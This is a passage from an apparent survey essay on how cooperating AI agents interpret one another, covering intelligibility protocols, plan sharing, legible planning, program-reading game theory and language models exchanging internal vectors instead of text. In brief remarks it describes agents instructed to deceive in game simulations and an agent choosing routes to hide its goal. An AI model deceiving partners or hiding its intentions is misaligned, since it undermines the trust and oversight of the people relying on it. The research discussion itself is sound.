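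REVISE can mislead in the opposite direction. An agent that adopted whatever its partner sent would send REVISE every time, and its sessions would count as intelligible to it.

The protocol also assumes that the agents are compatible, meaning that they always give the same answer about whether two predictions match and whether two explanations agree. Baskar and colleagues prove that every session ends if the agents are compatible and repeated replies are limited. Without compatibility, the agents can loop indefinitely. For two logic-based agents, a standard test of rule equivalence can determine whether their explanations agree. Omicini's example requires comparing a logical proof with a neural network's output, which is much harder. Baskar and colleagues suggest that agents could establish some common ground before a session, but do not describe how.

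### Tests with a language model

Language models can at least produce predictions and explanations in ordinary words. *Multi-Turn Human–LLM Interaction Through the Lens of a Two-Way Intelligibility Protocol* (Mestha, Sathyanarayana and colleagues, 2024) implements PXP with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model diagnosed diseases from X-rays and proposed ways to synthesise drug molecules. In the X-ray test, a database of human-written diagnoses and reports replaced the human expert, and a second language model judged whether the reports were consistent with Claude's. In the synthesis test, two chemists with different levels of training worked with the model. Each test had 20 sessions of at most ten messages. The X-ray figures are medians of five runs.

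| Sessions out of 20 | X-rays | Synthesis, controlled test | Synthesis, first chemist | Synthesis, second chemist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way intelligible | 19 | 18 | 19 | 17 |
| Model revised at least once and never refuted or rejected | 15 | 10 | 8 | 11 |
| Human side revised at least once and never refuted or rejected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first row is less impressive than it looks because the rules had become easier to satisfy. Neither side could send REJECT until the session reached a minimum length. Before then, an agent that disagreed with its partner on everything sent REVISE if it had changed its own answer at all, even if the new answer was no closer to the partner's. In Baskar and colleagues' version, a revision had to end in agreement.

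The other two rows show that the model did most of the adapting. The database couldn't revise anything because its contents were fixed, but no chemist changed position in a session without also refuting or rejecting the model's position at some point. That is reasonable when an expert is correcting a model. When two software agents work together, however, neither may be an expert, and a model that readily defers to its partner would be a poor check on the partner's mistakes. In the controlled tests, Mestha and colleagues guarded against this by letting the model revise only if its accuracy on a separate set of cases improved.

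Their software could also connect two machine agents, but they don't report testing this. The results show that a language model can follow the protocol and use an expert's corrections, but not whether two models would correct each other.

### Is this more than interoperability?

The main objection is that cooperating agents need only interoperability. The precedent agent sends "succeeds, 80%" in an agreed format. The statute agent, or some third program, combines this with other opinions by a fixed rule, and engineers test the whole system on decided cases. If the proposals are good, the agents cooperate well, and saying that they also interpret each other would add nothing measurable.

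Engineers have worked most on interoperability. Yuan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Message Passing*, reviewed 18 protocols for communication between agents, including Anthropic's Model Context Protocol and Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol. They considered whether messages arrive reliably, whether sender and receiver share a format, and whether the two mean the same thing. The protocols increasingly handle delivery and format well but do little to help agents clarify a request, agree on its context or verify that they have understood it. An agent can parse the instruction "Book a flight to Springfield" perfectly and still book a flight to the wrong state. Designers of older languages such as KQML and FIPA-ACL paid more attention to meaning, but these languages relied on hand-written ontologies and were often too rigid for open-ended use.

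Yuan and colleagues conclude that a standard for communication is not a standard for understanding. Part of this gap may matter less than it seems, because an agent built on a language model can ask "Which Springfield?" in plain English even if the protocol has no special message for that question. The survey is mainly about what a message means rather than the reasons behind it. The statute agent could ask whether "succeeds" refers to the first hearing or the final appeal, get a clear answer, and still not know why its partner expects the worker to win.

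The statute agent needs to know the reason for its partner's prediction to do more than accept it, ignore it or average it with its own. Given the rule about hospital stays, the statute agent can check whether this worker was in hospital, and it can add an exception to its own rule on deadlines for use in later cases. If its partner relied on the size of the company, it can object that size is legally irrelevant. It can do none of this with only a figure of 80%, however well both agents understand the format.

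Someone who holds the objection can reply that past performance often makes reasons unnecessary. Suppose the precedent agent is right in 85% of cases and the statute agent in 75%, and they disagree in 20%. The precedent agent must then be right in three quarters of the disagreements, so a system that always follows it will be right 85% of the time. Using reasons to settle every disagreement correctly would raise this only to 90%, which might not justify making both agents explain themselves. But the calculation assumes a long record on similar cases. An agent that has just joined an open system has no such record, and an agent's record on ordinary claims may be a poor guide to how it will handle an unusual one.

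There is practical evidence that reasons help a partner make corrections, though it comes from a person working with a machine. Baskar and colleagues describe PEIRS, a program from the early 1990s that interpreted pathology reports and showed the rules behind each conclusion. When a pathologist disagreed and supplied a correction, the program changed its rules to fit. In about 120 working days, a pathologist with no programming experience expanded it from about 200 rules to 950. It then reached the right conclusion for the right reasons about 92% of the time. If the program had shown only its conclusions, the pathologist could have marked them right or wrong but could not have seen which rule to repair.

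The evidence that a machine can use reasons is less direct. Baskar and colleagues cite drug design experiments that gave neural networks logical statements about why molecules behaved as they did. The statements were derived from chemists' knowledge. One kind of network improved on 71 of 73 datasets and another on 63. Baskar and colleagues count this as human knowledge being intelligible to a machine, even though chemists could not understand the resulting networks. But the statements also described the molecules in more detail, so the networks may have improved because of the added detail, without using the statements as reasons.

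Engineers could add a field for reasons to the message format, and the objector could then call the whole exchange interoperability. But the format would guarantee only that the field was filled in. "Interpretability" here means that the statute agent can use the contents to find a mistake, and that would still vary from one partner to the next. Not every pair of agents needs it. If the statute agent only had to enter the precedent agent's verdicts in the court's database, a shared format would be enough.

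## Whether agents must interpret each other to plan together

Planning together demands more of two agents than passing on a verdict does, because each agent's best move depends on what the other is about to do. Omicini argued that such agents should share how they reason, but they may be able to plan with much less. At a courier firm, for example, the van agent might know only the warehouse agent's next action, such as loading parcels at dock 2. It might also know that agent's plan for the whole morning or why dock 2 comes first, or even have a copy of the program that made the plan.

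If the van agent knows the warehouse agent's next action, it can avoid sending a van to an empty dock. If it knows the plan, it can also schedule its own morning. Knowing the reasons for the plan should help most when the plan fails. If dock 2 floods, a van agent that has only the plan must wait for a new one. If it also knows that dock 2 came first because the parcels there are frozen, it can send the refrigerated van to wherever those parcels are now. With a copy of the warehouse agent's program, it could work out how that agent will respond to the flood.

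### Guessing the next action

Researchers had long written models of other agents by hand, often assuming that an agent plans more or less rationally towards a goal. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network to build such models from behaviour alone. Psychologists use "theory of mind" to mean the human ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others. The network received records of agents moving around small grids with walls and coloured objects. One part summarised how an agent had behaved in earlier episodes, and another summarised the current episode. A third used both summaries to predict the agent's next move and which object it would eventually take.

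In one experiment, the network learned from 120 trained agents and then made predictions about 120 new ones. Some agents were blind, some could see nearby squares but had no memory, and some had both sight and memory. The network was not given these categories, but it distinguished them from the agents' behaviour. It also split the sighted agents without memory into two groups that followed walls in opposite directions, a difference the researchers hadn't known about.

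The network also learned to predict how agents act when they are wrong about the world. In a version of a classic test for children, an agent saw its favourite object and then had to walk away to reach another square. Sometimes the object moved while the agent couldn't see it. The network learned to predict that the agent would then act as if the object were still in its old place.

The agents in these experiments acted alone, however, and the network only observed them. The results show that a machine can model another machine without access to its workings, but not whether this helps the two work together.

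Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues (2026), in *Observe, Share, or Predict?*, tested this with language models. In a simulated home, one copy of a model controlled a robot and another controlled a simulated human, and the two did chores such as moving plates from the dining table to the kitchen. They couldn't send each other messages. The researchers independently switched three conditions on and off for agents in the same room: seeing what their partner was doing, pooling what they knew about the objects in the house, and having to predict the partner's next action before choosing their own. They ran all eight combinations on 1,000 tasks with each of four models.

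Seeing the partner reduced wasted effort for every model. Pooling knowledge about objects cut the number of steps by up to 25% but hardly changed how often the agents succeeded. Having to predict the partner lowered the success rate in 15 of 16 comparisons.

Even with complete knowledge of the house, the two Llama models predicted the wrong type of action for their partner more than half the time. Some of the correct predictions only described what the partner was already doing.

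This is good evidence against making an agent guess what its partner will do, but weaker evidence against the value of knowing, since a correct forecast might still have helped. The prompt that asked for predictions also described the partner's abilities, so some of the effect may have come from that description. The four models were also fairly small or cheap, and a stronger model might predict well enough to benefit.

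The weakest model did worst when it pooled object knowledge with its partner but couldn't see the partner. The pooled records didn't show who had moved an object, so the model could learn that a cup was now in the kitchen without learning how it got there. Szlatincsán and colleagues suspect it did badly because it had trouble working out who had caused such changes. An agent may therefore need to know a little about its partner to understand their shared environment.

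### Announcing the plan

If an agent announces its plan, its partner doesn't have to guess it. Hill, Koh and Jishnuanandh (2025), in *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts*, compared two ways for a pair of agents to communicate on a grid with two goals, where the agents had to end up on different goals. In the first, each agent sent one bit per step, and the pair learned by trial and error how to use it. In the second, each agent simulated several of its own future steps and compressed them into a message. Hill and colleagues report that the second method did better as the task became more complex.

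The comparison doesn't show that the plan itself made the difference, because the plan messages could carry far more than one bit and the agents that sent them had an extra model to plan with. *Empowering Multi-Robot Cooperation via Sequential World Models* (2025) has a similar problem. Its robots cooperated better when they received their partners' predicted trajectories than when they predicted only their own. They also did better than robots that exchanged single-step messages, but those robots had no predictive model.

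*Decentralized Master-Mind* (2026) comes closer to separating the effect of sharing plans from the effect of sharing information in general. Its agents have to reach their destinations without getting in each other's way. Over several rounds, they revise their intended actions and send the revisions to their neighbours. One set of tests kept each agent's decision process the same and changed only what its neighbours received. The neighbours benefited more from the sender's evolving intentions than from a description of its state.

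They also shuffled the messages, so that agents received messages meant for other agents. The amount of information stayed the same, but success fell. Extra information therefore can't account for the whole benefit, and the messages have to match the receiving agent's situation. However, the agents had already been trained to rely on such messages, so scrambling them would probably have done some harm whatever they contained.

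Language models also depend heavily on talking to each other. When *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) removed communication, memory and reasoning in turn from teams of agents, coordination suffered most without communication.

| What the message did | Gemini | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed a joint target | 39.1% | 30.6% |
| Assigned an action to a teammate | 41.1% | 31.1% |
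| Coordinated timing | 35.7% | 21.7% |

These messages are about who should do what and when. None of the experiments compares the same plan sent with and without the reasons behind it, which would show what reasons add. Ideally, such a test would also disrupt the plan halfway through, since that is when knowing about the frozen parcels would help the van agent.

### Actions that reveal a plan

Agents that can't or shouldn't exchange messages can still make their plans easy to infer. *Explicability?* (Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2018) surveyed research on robots that plan with an observer in mind and distinguished three terms that researchers had used in overlapping ways.

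A plan is *explicable* if it is close to what the observer expects from an agent with a known goal. A van that takes the shortest road to its dock behaves explicably. If it takes a longer road because its load is too tall to fit under a bridge, its behaviour is inexplicable to anyone who doesn't know the load's height.

A plan is *predictable* if an observer who knows the goal can tell how the plan will continue. When two roads to the dock are equally short, both are explicable, but the observer can't predict which one the van will take. If the van's first turn leaves only one way to continue, the rest is predictable. Once the tall van is on a road with no exits, its detour could also be predictable but still inexplicable.

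A plan is *legible* if it reveals the goal. Suppose the observer doesn't know which of three docks the van is heading for. If the van drives down the middle of the yard, all three remain possible. If it turns at once towards the third, the observer can rule out the others. In Chakraborti and colleagues' formal version, the agent looks for a plan that reaches its own goal while minimising

the number of goals g for which the observer could complete the actions seen so far into a plan that reaches g

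In the yard, the turn reduces this number from three to one.

The survey is about human observers, but its mathematics doesn't require the observer to be human. It describes the observer by a set of beliefs about what actions do, a current state, one or more possible goals, and a level of computing ability, a description that also fits a planning program. Almost all the work surveyed assumed perfectly rational observers, whom Chakraborti and colleagues call "(super-)humans", and this assumption suits a program much better than a person. An engineer may also be able to inspect a program's planning model directly, whereas researchers have had to estimate people's expectations from their feedback.

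The empirical findings transfer less easily. Studies of people working with robots found that legible motion suits collaboration better than predictable motion, but this might not hold between two programs. The surveyed work also treats the observer as passive. When two vans share a yard, each both observes and acts, and each may change its route in response to the other's signals.

An agent that can send messages may not need to signal through its route, since telling the other van "dock 3" is easier than taking a detour. An agent that wants to hide its destination can use the same calculation. A van from a rival firm, for example, could pick the route that could lead to as many of the docks as possible.

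### Cooperating with a program one can read

The clearest theoretical case for knowing a partner's program comes from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, use these payoffs:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
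|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 2 for you, 2 for your partner | −1 for you, 3 for your partner |
| You defect | 3 for you, −1 for your partner | 0 for both |

Whatever your partner does, you score one point more by defecting than by cooperating. Two rational players who meet once will therefore both defect and score 0, although each would have scored 2 if both had cooperated.

In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz considered what happens if the players submit programs that can read each other before choosing. One such program, which researchers now call CliqueBot, cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two copies cooperate and earn 2 each. If one player switches to any other program, the other player's CliqueBot defects, and the player who switched gets at most 0. Neither player gains by switching alone, so the pair is what Tennenholtz called a program equilibrium.

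CliqueBot compares two texts without interpreting either, and it could do this even if both were in a language it couldn't run. This also makes it brittle. If someone renames a variable in one copy, the two programs behave as before towards all other programs but now defect against each other. Programs that two firms wrote independently, with the same intentions, would almost certainly not match.

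Later researchers replaced the comparison with a search for a proof. DupocBot, short for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation", searches for a proof, up to some maximum length, that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. As long as its logic proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit it. It also doesn't require the opponent's code to be written in any particular way.

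It isn't obvious what two DupocBots do, because each cooperates only if it can first prove that the other will. Andrew Critch and co-authors showed in 2022 that they cooperate if they can search long enough for a proof. The argument relies on a version of Löb's theorem. Roughly, a system that can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" can also prove the statement itself. Here the statement is that DupocBot cooperates with its copy. If a short enough proof of this exists, DupocBot will find it and cooperate, which makes the statement true. The system can prove this implication from DupocBot's code, so by the theorem it can also prove that DupocBot cooperates with its copy.

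The same reasoning can lead to bad results, even when each agent can read the other's program perfectly. CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Two CupodBots defect against each other, even though this rule sounds friendlier than DupocBot's, because the self-fulfilling proof is now a proof of defection. Duclaux and colleagues proved that when DupocBot meets CupodBot, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

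Other programs simulate their opponent, but two programs that naively simulate each other never finish. Still others receive only a score for how similar the opponent is to themselves. Duclaux and colleagues extended the proof-based approach to partial knowledge. Their programs receive a probability for each program the opponent might be, and cooperate if the probability is high enough that it is one they would cooperate with.

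The researchers used eight programs and varied how much of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity this information removed. When programs required 80% confidence, every equilibrium was mutual defection if the information removed 47% of the uncertainty. At 48%, full cooperation became an equilibrium, and every simulated population reached it. When programs required 50% confidence, the threshold was 14% for information about behaviour and 7% for information about code. Programs that required certainty needed full transparency.

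These thresholds depend on the eight programs and on an unproven assumption about how long certain proofs have to be. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still allows full cooperation, but there is no single threshold. Either way, cooperation can survive without complete knowledge of a partner.

This result has limited bearing on joint planning, because agents that share a goal have no temptation to defect and so don't have the problem that these programs solve. DupocBot uses its partner's code to determine how the partner will act towards it, but not the partner's reasons. Still, knowing only the partner's next action wouldn't be enough to sustain cooperation, since a player who knew that its partner would cooperate regardless would do best to defect. The programs sustain cooperation because each one's action depends on what it finds in the other's code.

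### Language models reading code

Language models can read programs, though they can't prove much about each other's weights. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models the code for 239 strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each one would cooperate for ten rounds in a row with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers removed comments and informative class names. It was right 84.2% of the time when they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string, so it was evidently following the logic.

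In a second experiment, a model called Kimi K2 played both sides. Each side wrote a program that could read the opponent's program, and the two programs played ten rounds. Then each side saw the opponent's code and the results, and wrote a new program. They did this ten times. The programs used the opponent's code most the first time and much less afterwards, when they mostly responded to the opponent's moves.

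This makes sense in a repeated game, where a program can return whatever treatment it receives. A game played once has no earlier moves to respond to, yet the model that wrote the programs still adapted to its opponent. Another model, acting as judge, classified only 9.9% of the later programs as developed independently of what the opponent had done.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner mainly compared agents with different instructions, rather than agents with and without access to code, so their results don't show how much reading code helped. Transparency also didn't always lead to cooperation. They simulated competition between agents told to maximise their payoffs honestly, agents told to use deception, and agents told only to maximise their payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, both the honest and the deceptive agents could persist. In a game about collecting coins, the agents told only to maximise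 their payoffs took over. They also cite a 2020 paper by Hutter in which agents that were transparent to each other did not learn to cooperate by trial and error.

### A road that slows everyone down

More information can leave every agent worse off. Weller illustrates this with Braess's paradox, using an example from the mathematician Frank Kelly. Six drivers travel from a start to a finish through either a northern or a southern junction. On the northern route, the first road takes 10 units of time for each car on it, and the second takes 50 units plus one for each car. The southern route has the same two roads in the opposite order. Three drivers take each route, so each trip takes (10 × 3) + (50 + 3) = 83 units.

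Now the drivers learn of a road from the northern junction to the southern one, which takes 10 plus the number of cars on it. A northern driver who tries it needs 30 + 11 + 40 = 81, which saves 2. But the southern drivers now have an extra car on their last road and need 93. One of them can reduce his or her time to 92 by starting north and taking the new road as well.

| | Northern route | Southern route | New road | Total delay |
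|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 3 drivers, 83 each | 3 drivers, 83 each | unknown | 498 |
| One driver switches | 2 drivers, 82 each | 3 drivers, 93 each | 1 driver, 81 | 524 |
| A second driver switches | 2 drivers, 92 each | 2 drivers, 92 each | 2 drivers, 92 each | 552 |

At this point, nobody can save time by changing route, and everyone is 9 units slower than before.

News about roadworks can have the same effect. Suppose roadworks add 30 to the new road on half the days. Drivers who don't know which days these are expect an average of 15 extra, so they avoid the road and need 83. If they do know, they use the road on clear days and need 92, and they avoid it on the other days and need 83. Their average rises to 87.5.

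The paradox depends on each driver minimising only their own delay. A driver who cared about the total delay would see that the first switch raises it from 498 to 524, and would not switch. Agents with one shared goal can therefore learn about the road and leave it empty. But agents with the same owner may still have different goals. If the courier firm scored each van on its own speed, its vans would behave like Kelly's drivers.

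The drivers learn about a road, not about each other, so the example is also weaker evidence against mutual interpretation than it may seem. If they could read one another's programs, they could avoid the worse outcome in the way CliqueBot does. Each program would stay off the new road if the other five were exact copies, and otherwise choose its route selfishly. Anyone who switched programs would then need at least 92 instead of 83.

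Weller's other example does involve information about partners. In simulations by Hammond and Axelrod, agents could see which of several groups a partner belonged to. Over many generations, most came to cooperate within their own group and defect against everyone else. Because a group label doesn't show how a partner reasons, the simulations are a warning about partial information that lets agents sort their partners without understanding them.

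### Coordinating without understanding

Many agents work together without interpreting each other. *Towards an Intention Abstraction Layer for Autonomous Industrial Systems* (2026) gives the example of the Contract Net protocol, which allocates tasks through bidding. If the courier firm used it, the warehouse agent would announce a delivery, each van would bid according to its distance, and the nearest would get the job. No van would need to know why the parcel was urgent or how the others had calculated their bids.

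Training can have the same effect. After Hill and colleagues had trained the agents that exchanged single bits, they replaced every message with a zero. The messages had influenced behaviour, since one agent moved up 13.5% of the time after receiving a zero and 4.5% of the time after receiving a one. Yet the pair's success rate fell only from 89.4% to 88.6%, or from 31.9% to 30.3% when the agents could see only nearby squares. In the first case, the agents could see each other and both goals, and their training seems to have taught them nearly everything they needed. In the second, they failed most of the time with or without messages, so the small drop is weak evidence of how much a better message could have helped.

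Language models can use a partner's work without being told that they have a partner. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026), agents had access to a store that the researchers described as being for their own convenience. When an agent saw another agent's entry in a list, it went on to read an entry by another agent in 213 of 215 runs, and in 280 of 286 runs of a second version of the software. These figures measure whether agents read entries, not whether they made good use of them. But the agents needed only to see a relevant entry in a list, and didn't need a theory of who had put it there.

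Conventions work similarly. Drivers who all keep to the right avoid collisions without knowing each other's destinations. Szlatincsán and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Ashery and co-authors in which groups of language models arrived at shared conventions by interacting repeatedly. A convention can fail when a newcomer doesn't know it. If the courier firm replaced its warehouse agent with one from another maker, the van agent would respond to every string as before, unable to tell that the strings now meant something else.

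## What human-readable messages cost cooperating agents

Agents built on language models all learned human languages in training, so they start with a shared way to communicate that people can also read. If they cooperate as well in words as in any other medium, requiring human-readable messages doesn't make them cooperate less well. Researchers have tested whether they do by letting models exchange internal numbers instead of text and comparing the results.

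### From numbers to words and back

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that is often several thousand long, and passes the vector through a stack of layers that adjust it based on the earlier tokens. The model uses the final vector to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

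When one model sends another a message, it writes tokens, software delivers them, and the receiving model runs them through its own layers to build its own vectors. *Beyond tokens* (2026), a survey of alternatives, calls this process the language bottleneck.

Suppose the courier firm rebuilds its warehouse agent on a language model. The model gives "dock 2" a probability of 55% and "dock 3" 45%, and writes "dock 2". The van agent can't tell that dock 3 was almost as likely. Ramesh and Li (2025) describe a second loss of information in *Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents*. Vectors from the middle layers contain many facts about the things a text mentions, but the last layers drop whatever doesn't help predict the next token.

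The sender could avoid some of this loss by writing "probably dock 2, possibly dock 3", but every extra token takes time. In *Cache-to-Cache*, Fu, Min and colleagues (2025) timed an exchange between two very small models. Writing an 80-token message took 1.3 of the exchange's 1.6 seconds.

Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, calculated how much text a vector could be worth. They assumed that a vector of d numbers encodes d independent features, each of which is present, absent or reversed. That allows 3ᵈ different vectors, so with a vocabulary of V tokens, expressing any one of them requires

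number of tokens ≥ d × log 3 / log V

For Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion parameters, this comes to about 236 tokens per vector. The figure estimates how much a vector could hold if the assumption is right, but doesn't measure how much a receiver gets out of it. A vector could take many words to describe and still tell the receiver little, as a page of random letters would.

### Messages made of vectors

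In 2016 and 2017, before language models could hold a conversation, several groups trained agents by trial and error to develop private codes in games, much as the courier agents developed their strings. Ramesh and Li write that learning a meaningful language from scratch has remained difficult, and that language models offered a way around the problem. In 2019, Lowe and co-authors showed that a message can depend on what the sender knows even when the receiver ignores it. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (Zhang and Emu, 2026) applies this result to newer systems.

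In latent communication, models exchange internal vectors instead of words. To do this, Ramesh and Li pause the receiving model after layer 26, replace the vector for the last token of its prompt with the sender's vector from the same layer, and let the receiver continue. In one of their games, the sender read that Alice was at the Acropolis of Athens, and the receiver had to name the country she was in.

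Other methods pass on the sender's cache, which holds a key and a value from each layer for every token the model has processed. When the model processes a later token, it uses the keys to determine which earlier tokens are relevant and the values to retrieve information from them. With the keys and values stored, the model doesn't have to process the whole text again for each new token.

Zou and colleagues' system, LatentMAS, passes the cache between copies of one model. In one arrangement, four copies act as planner, critic, refiner and solver, and only the solver writes text. An agent reasons by feeding its final vector back in as the next input, up to 80 times, without choosing a token. The software then places that agent's cache in front of the next agent's.

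Cache-to-Cache, a method from Fu and colleagues, connects different models. Both models read the question, and a trained converter merges the sender's cache into the receiver's. A gate at each layer determines whether the receiver uses the merged version. The language models themselves stay unchanged.

Models that share caches must have more in common than models that exchange text. Copies of one model can share caches directly, as *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) notes, while different models generally need some alignment. The method in *Think Before You Speak* (2026) needs no trained converter, but it works only if the two caches have the same dimensions, and its tests covered only models that divide text into tokens the same way.

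Models from different makers usually split text into tokens differently. *Prefill-Free Cross-Family KV Cache Transfer for Heterogeneous Multi-Agent LLMs* (Yun, Lim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "unbelievable", which is one token for Qwen3 and three for Ministral-3, so the entries in the two models' caches stop lining up mid-sentence. The paper's method, HeteroFold, matches tokens that end at the same character. It then combines three of the sender's layers for each layer of the receiver, and adjusts the result until the receiver's attention is close to what it would have been if the receiver had read the text.

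### Vectors against text

The table gives accuracy in some of the main experiments. GSM8K contains school maths problems, GPQA-Diamond contains graduate-level science questions, and ARC-Challenge contains difficult school science questions.

| Method | Models | Task | One model alone | With text | With vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramesh and Li | Two copies of Llama-3.1-8B | Naming Alice's country | 2% | 77% | 83% |
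| Ramesh and Li | Llama-3.2-3B to Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 60% | 75% | 64% |
| LatentMAS | Four copies of Qwen3-8B | GSM8K | 81.1% | 92.3% | 93.8% |
| LatentMAS | Four copies of Qwen3-8B | GPQA-Diamond | 39.9% | 43.4% | 45.5% |
| Cache-to-Cache | Qwen2.5-0.5B to Qwen3-0.6B | ARC-Challenge | 41.0% | 49.5% | 54.5% |

Agents can work much faster when they don't exchange messages in text. On GPQA-Diamond, the LatentMAS agents finished in 854 seconds and wrote 4,571 tokens, while the agents that used text took 5,771 seconds and wrote 17,986. Cache-to-Cache took 0.36 seconds per ARC-Challenge question, compared with 1.00 for text. Ramesh and Li report that their method uses less than a quarter of the compute that text does. Some of the saving in LatentMAS comes from the agents also doing most of their reasoning without writing it down.

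The gains in accuracy are less impressive. Zou and colleagues report that LatentMAS was on average 2.8% more accurate than text when the agents worked in a chain, and 4.6% more accurate when several specialists reported to a summariser. But the differences they list for individual tasks on the Qwen3 models average only about 1.5 and 0.8 percentage points, respectively.

The text baselines could also have been stronger. In the main Cache-to-Cache tests, the sender was prompted to write one sentence of background knowledge without answering the question. The converter had no such restriction and was trained on 500,000 examples, while the models that exchanged text had no extra training.

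To measure how much the sender contributed, Fu and colleagues replaced it with a copy of the receiver. On each of four benchmarks, 85% to 90% of the improvement remained. The copy had no information that the receiver lacked, so most of the gain must have come from the converter's training and the second pass over the question. Using a different model as the sender added another 0.75 to 2 percentage points.

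In the game about Alice, giving the receiver the sender's whole prompt as text raised accuracy to 86%, slightly above the 83% for vectors, so words could carry the information. The sender, a fairly small model, had left out or garbled some of it when writing its own message, and a model that writes better would presumably lose less.

Ramesh and Li's other comparison used a stronger baseline, in which two models wrote answers and then revised them after reading each other's. On seven sets of 100 questions, vectors did better on five and tied on one. Text did clearly better on GSM8K, probably because the models could write out each step and check it, which a single vector doesn't allow.

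### Models from different makers

Yun and colleagues' test setup favoured text, because the baseline receiver read the original text and so lost nothing to a sender's summary. They tested six directions of transfer among Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B and Ministral-3-14B on nine benchmarks, and text scored higher than HeteroFold in 47 of the 54 comparisons. The gap varied widely. On GSM8K, Llama scored 85.7% from text and 55.1% from Qwen's converted cache, whereas Qwen scored 90.1% from text and 89.2% from Ministral's.

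In a few cases, a model answered more accurately from the converted cache than from the text. Llama answered 90.4% of ARC-Challenge questions correctly when it used Ministral's cache and 82.8% when it processed the text itself. Ministral is the larger model and did better on those questions, so the cache seems to have transferred some of what it had computed to Llama.

In a test of group decisions, agents that talked for 15 rounds did about equally well with HeteroFold and with text. Their average accuracy rose from 11.5% to 30.6% with HeteroFold and to 29.2% with text. HeteroFold's main advantage is speed with long documents. Passing a cache for 32,000 tokens from Llama to Ministral was 10.7 times faster than having Ministral read the tokens itself.

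Other methods compare better with text, though their text baselines may be easier to beat. *Dual-Cache Latent Space Communication between Heterogeneous Language Models* (2026) reports that its method scored higher than text on four of five datasets and ran 6.8 times as fast. In *J-Comm* (2026), Qwen3-8B sent messages to Llama-3.2-3B about the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond. Llama got 40 right alone, 73 with text and 75 with vectors, so text and vectors practically tied.

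Vectors seem to convey names poorly. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *XBridge* that when models of different design exchanged only vectors, the receiver often failed to identify which rare name the sender meant, and scored only about 30% on F1, a measure of overlap with the right answer. This would be a serious fault for a courier firm, where a model might confuse "van 17" with "van 71". They report that their method fixes the problem and beats text on seven tasks, with one eleventh of the delay.

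Passing vectors can also make the receiving model less accurate. When Ramesh and Li passed vectors from Qwen-2.5-1.5B to Gemma-2-2B without a converter, Gemma's score for writing accurate biographies fell from 83% to 73%. With text instead of vectors, the score was even lower, at 49.3%, so input from the smaller model hurt Gemma's accuracy in either form.

### Whether the receiver reads the vectors

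Extra vectors might put the receiver into a more useful state whatever they contain, so a better score doesn't show that the receiver has learned anything from the message. Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, tested this on LatentMAS by giving the receiver a cache from a different question.

The first test used made-up questions that the receiver could not answer alone. The sender saw a list of four invented names, each paired with an invented word, such as "invyqqz keeps signal word zevrlel". The receiver had to choose which of the four names went with a given word. Qwen3-8B got all 500 questions right in each of three runs when it received the sender's cache. When the sender had seen an irrelevant list, accuracy was between 23% and 25%, about the same as guessing.

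When Cheng and colleagues swapped in the cache for another question, about 64% of the receiver's answers matched the correct answer to that other question, which shows that the receiver was using the cache's contents.

This is a perfect result by the standard of δ-interpretability, because the error fell from about 75% to zero. But it requires fairly little interpretation, since the receiver is continuing from a copy of its own memory more than it is working out what a partner means. Zou and colleagues prove that a receiver gets the same result from a cache as from processing the same inputs itself, and the proof works because both agents are the same model.

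The results were very different on ordinary benchmarks, where the receiver could also see the question. Cheng and colleagues tested Qwen3 models on GSM8K, ARC-Challenge and the medical exam questions in MedQA. They ruled out a difference of more than 2.8 points between giving the receiver the right cache and giving it one from another question. They chose that limit because Zou and colleagues had claimed a gain of that size over text.

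On MedQA, replacing every number in the cache with zero lowered the receiver's score by 14.7 points, while using a cache from the wrong question lowered it by only 0.4. A δ calculated from the zeroed cache would therefore look good even though the content hardly mattered. The zeroed cache is also a doubtful baseline because it evidently disrupts the model as well as removing the message. In the test with invented names, it left Qwen3-8B with about 2% of its answers right, far below guessing. A receiver-relative test of communication needs a comparison with a normal message about something else.

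Zhang and Emu used such a comparison to split the effect of a LatentMAS message into two parts. The first is how much a message about a different problem changes accuracy, compared with no message. The second is what the right message adds to that.

| Model and task | Total effect, in points | From a message about another problem | Added by the right message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | +15.0 | +8.3 | +6.7 |
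| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | +10.0 | +8.1 | +1.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | −1.0 | −6.2 | +5.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | +1.7 | +4.0 | −2.3 |

On MATH-500, more than half of the benefit came from having a message at all. In the third row, the right message helped a good deal compared with a wrong one, but this only offset the harm done by adding a message, so the total effect is close to zero. Each row is based on 40 to 100 problems, and for the larger model the part added by the right message could easily be zero. Zhang and Emu did not try the same swap with written messages, which may help partly by giving the receiver more to work with.

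Cheng and colleagues ran their test of private information on two other systems. The released converter for Cache-to-Cache showed no detectable transfer of facts that only the sender had, while KVComm, which passes on a selection of layers, showed some. The test is a little unfair to Cache-to-Cache, which is designed for both models to read the same input, but the result means that its higher scores are not evidence that one model passed any information to the other.

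### What agents exchange in practice

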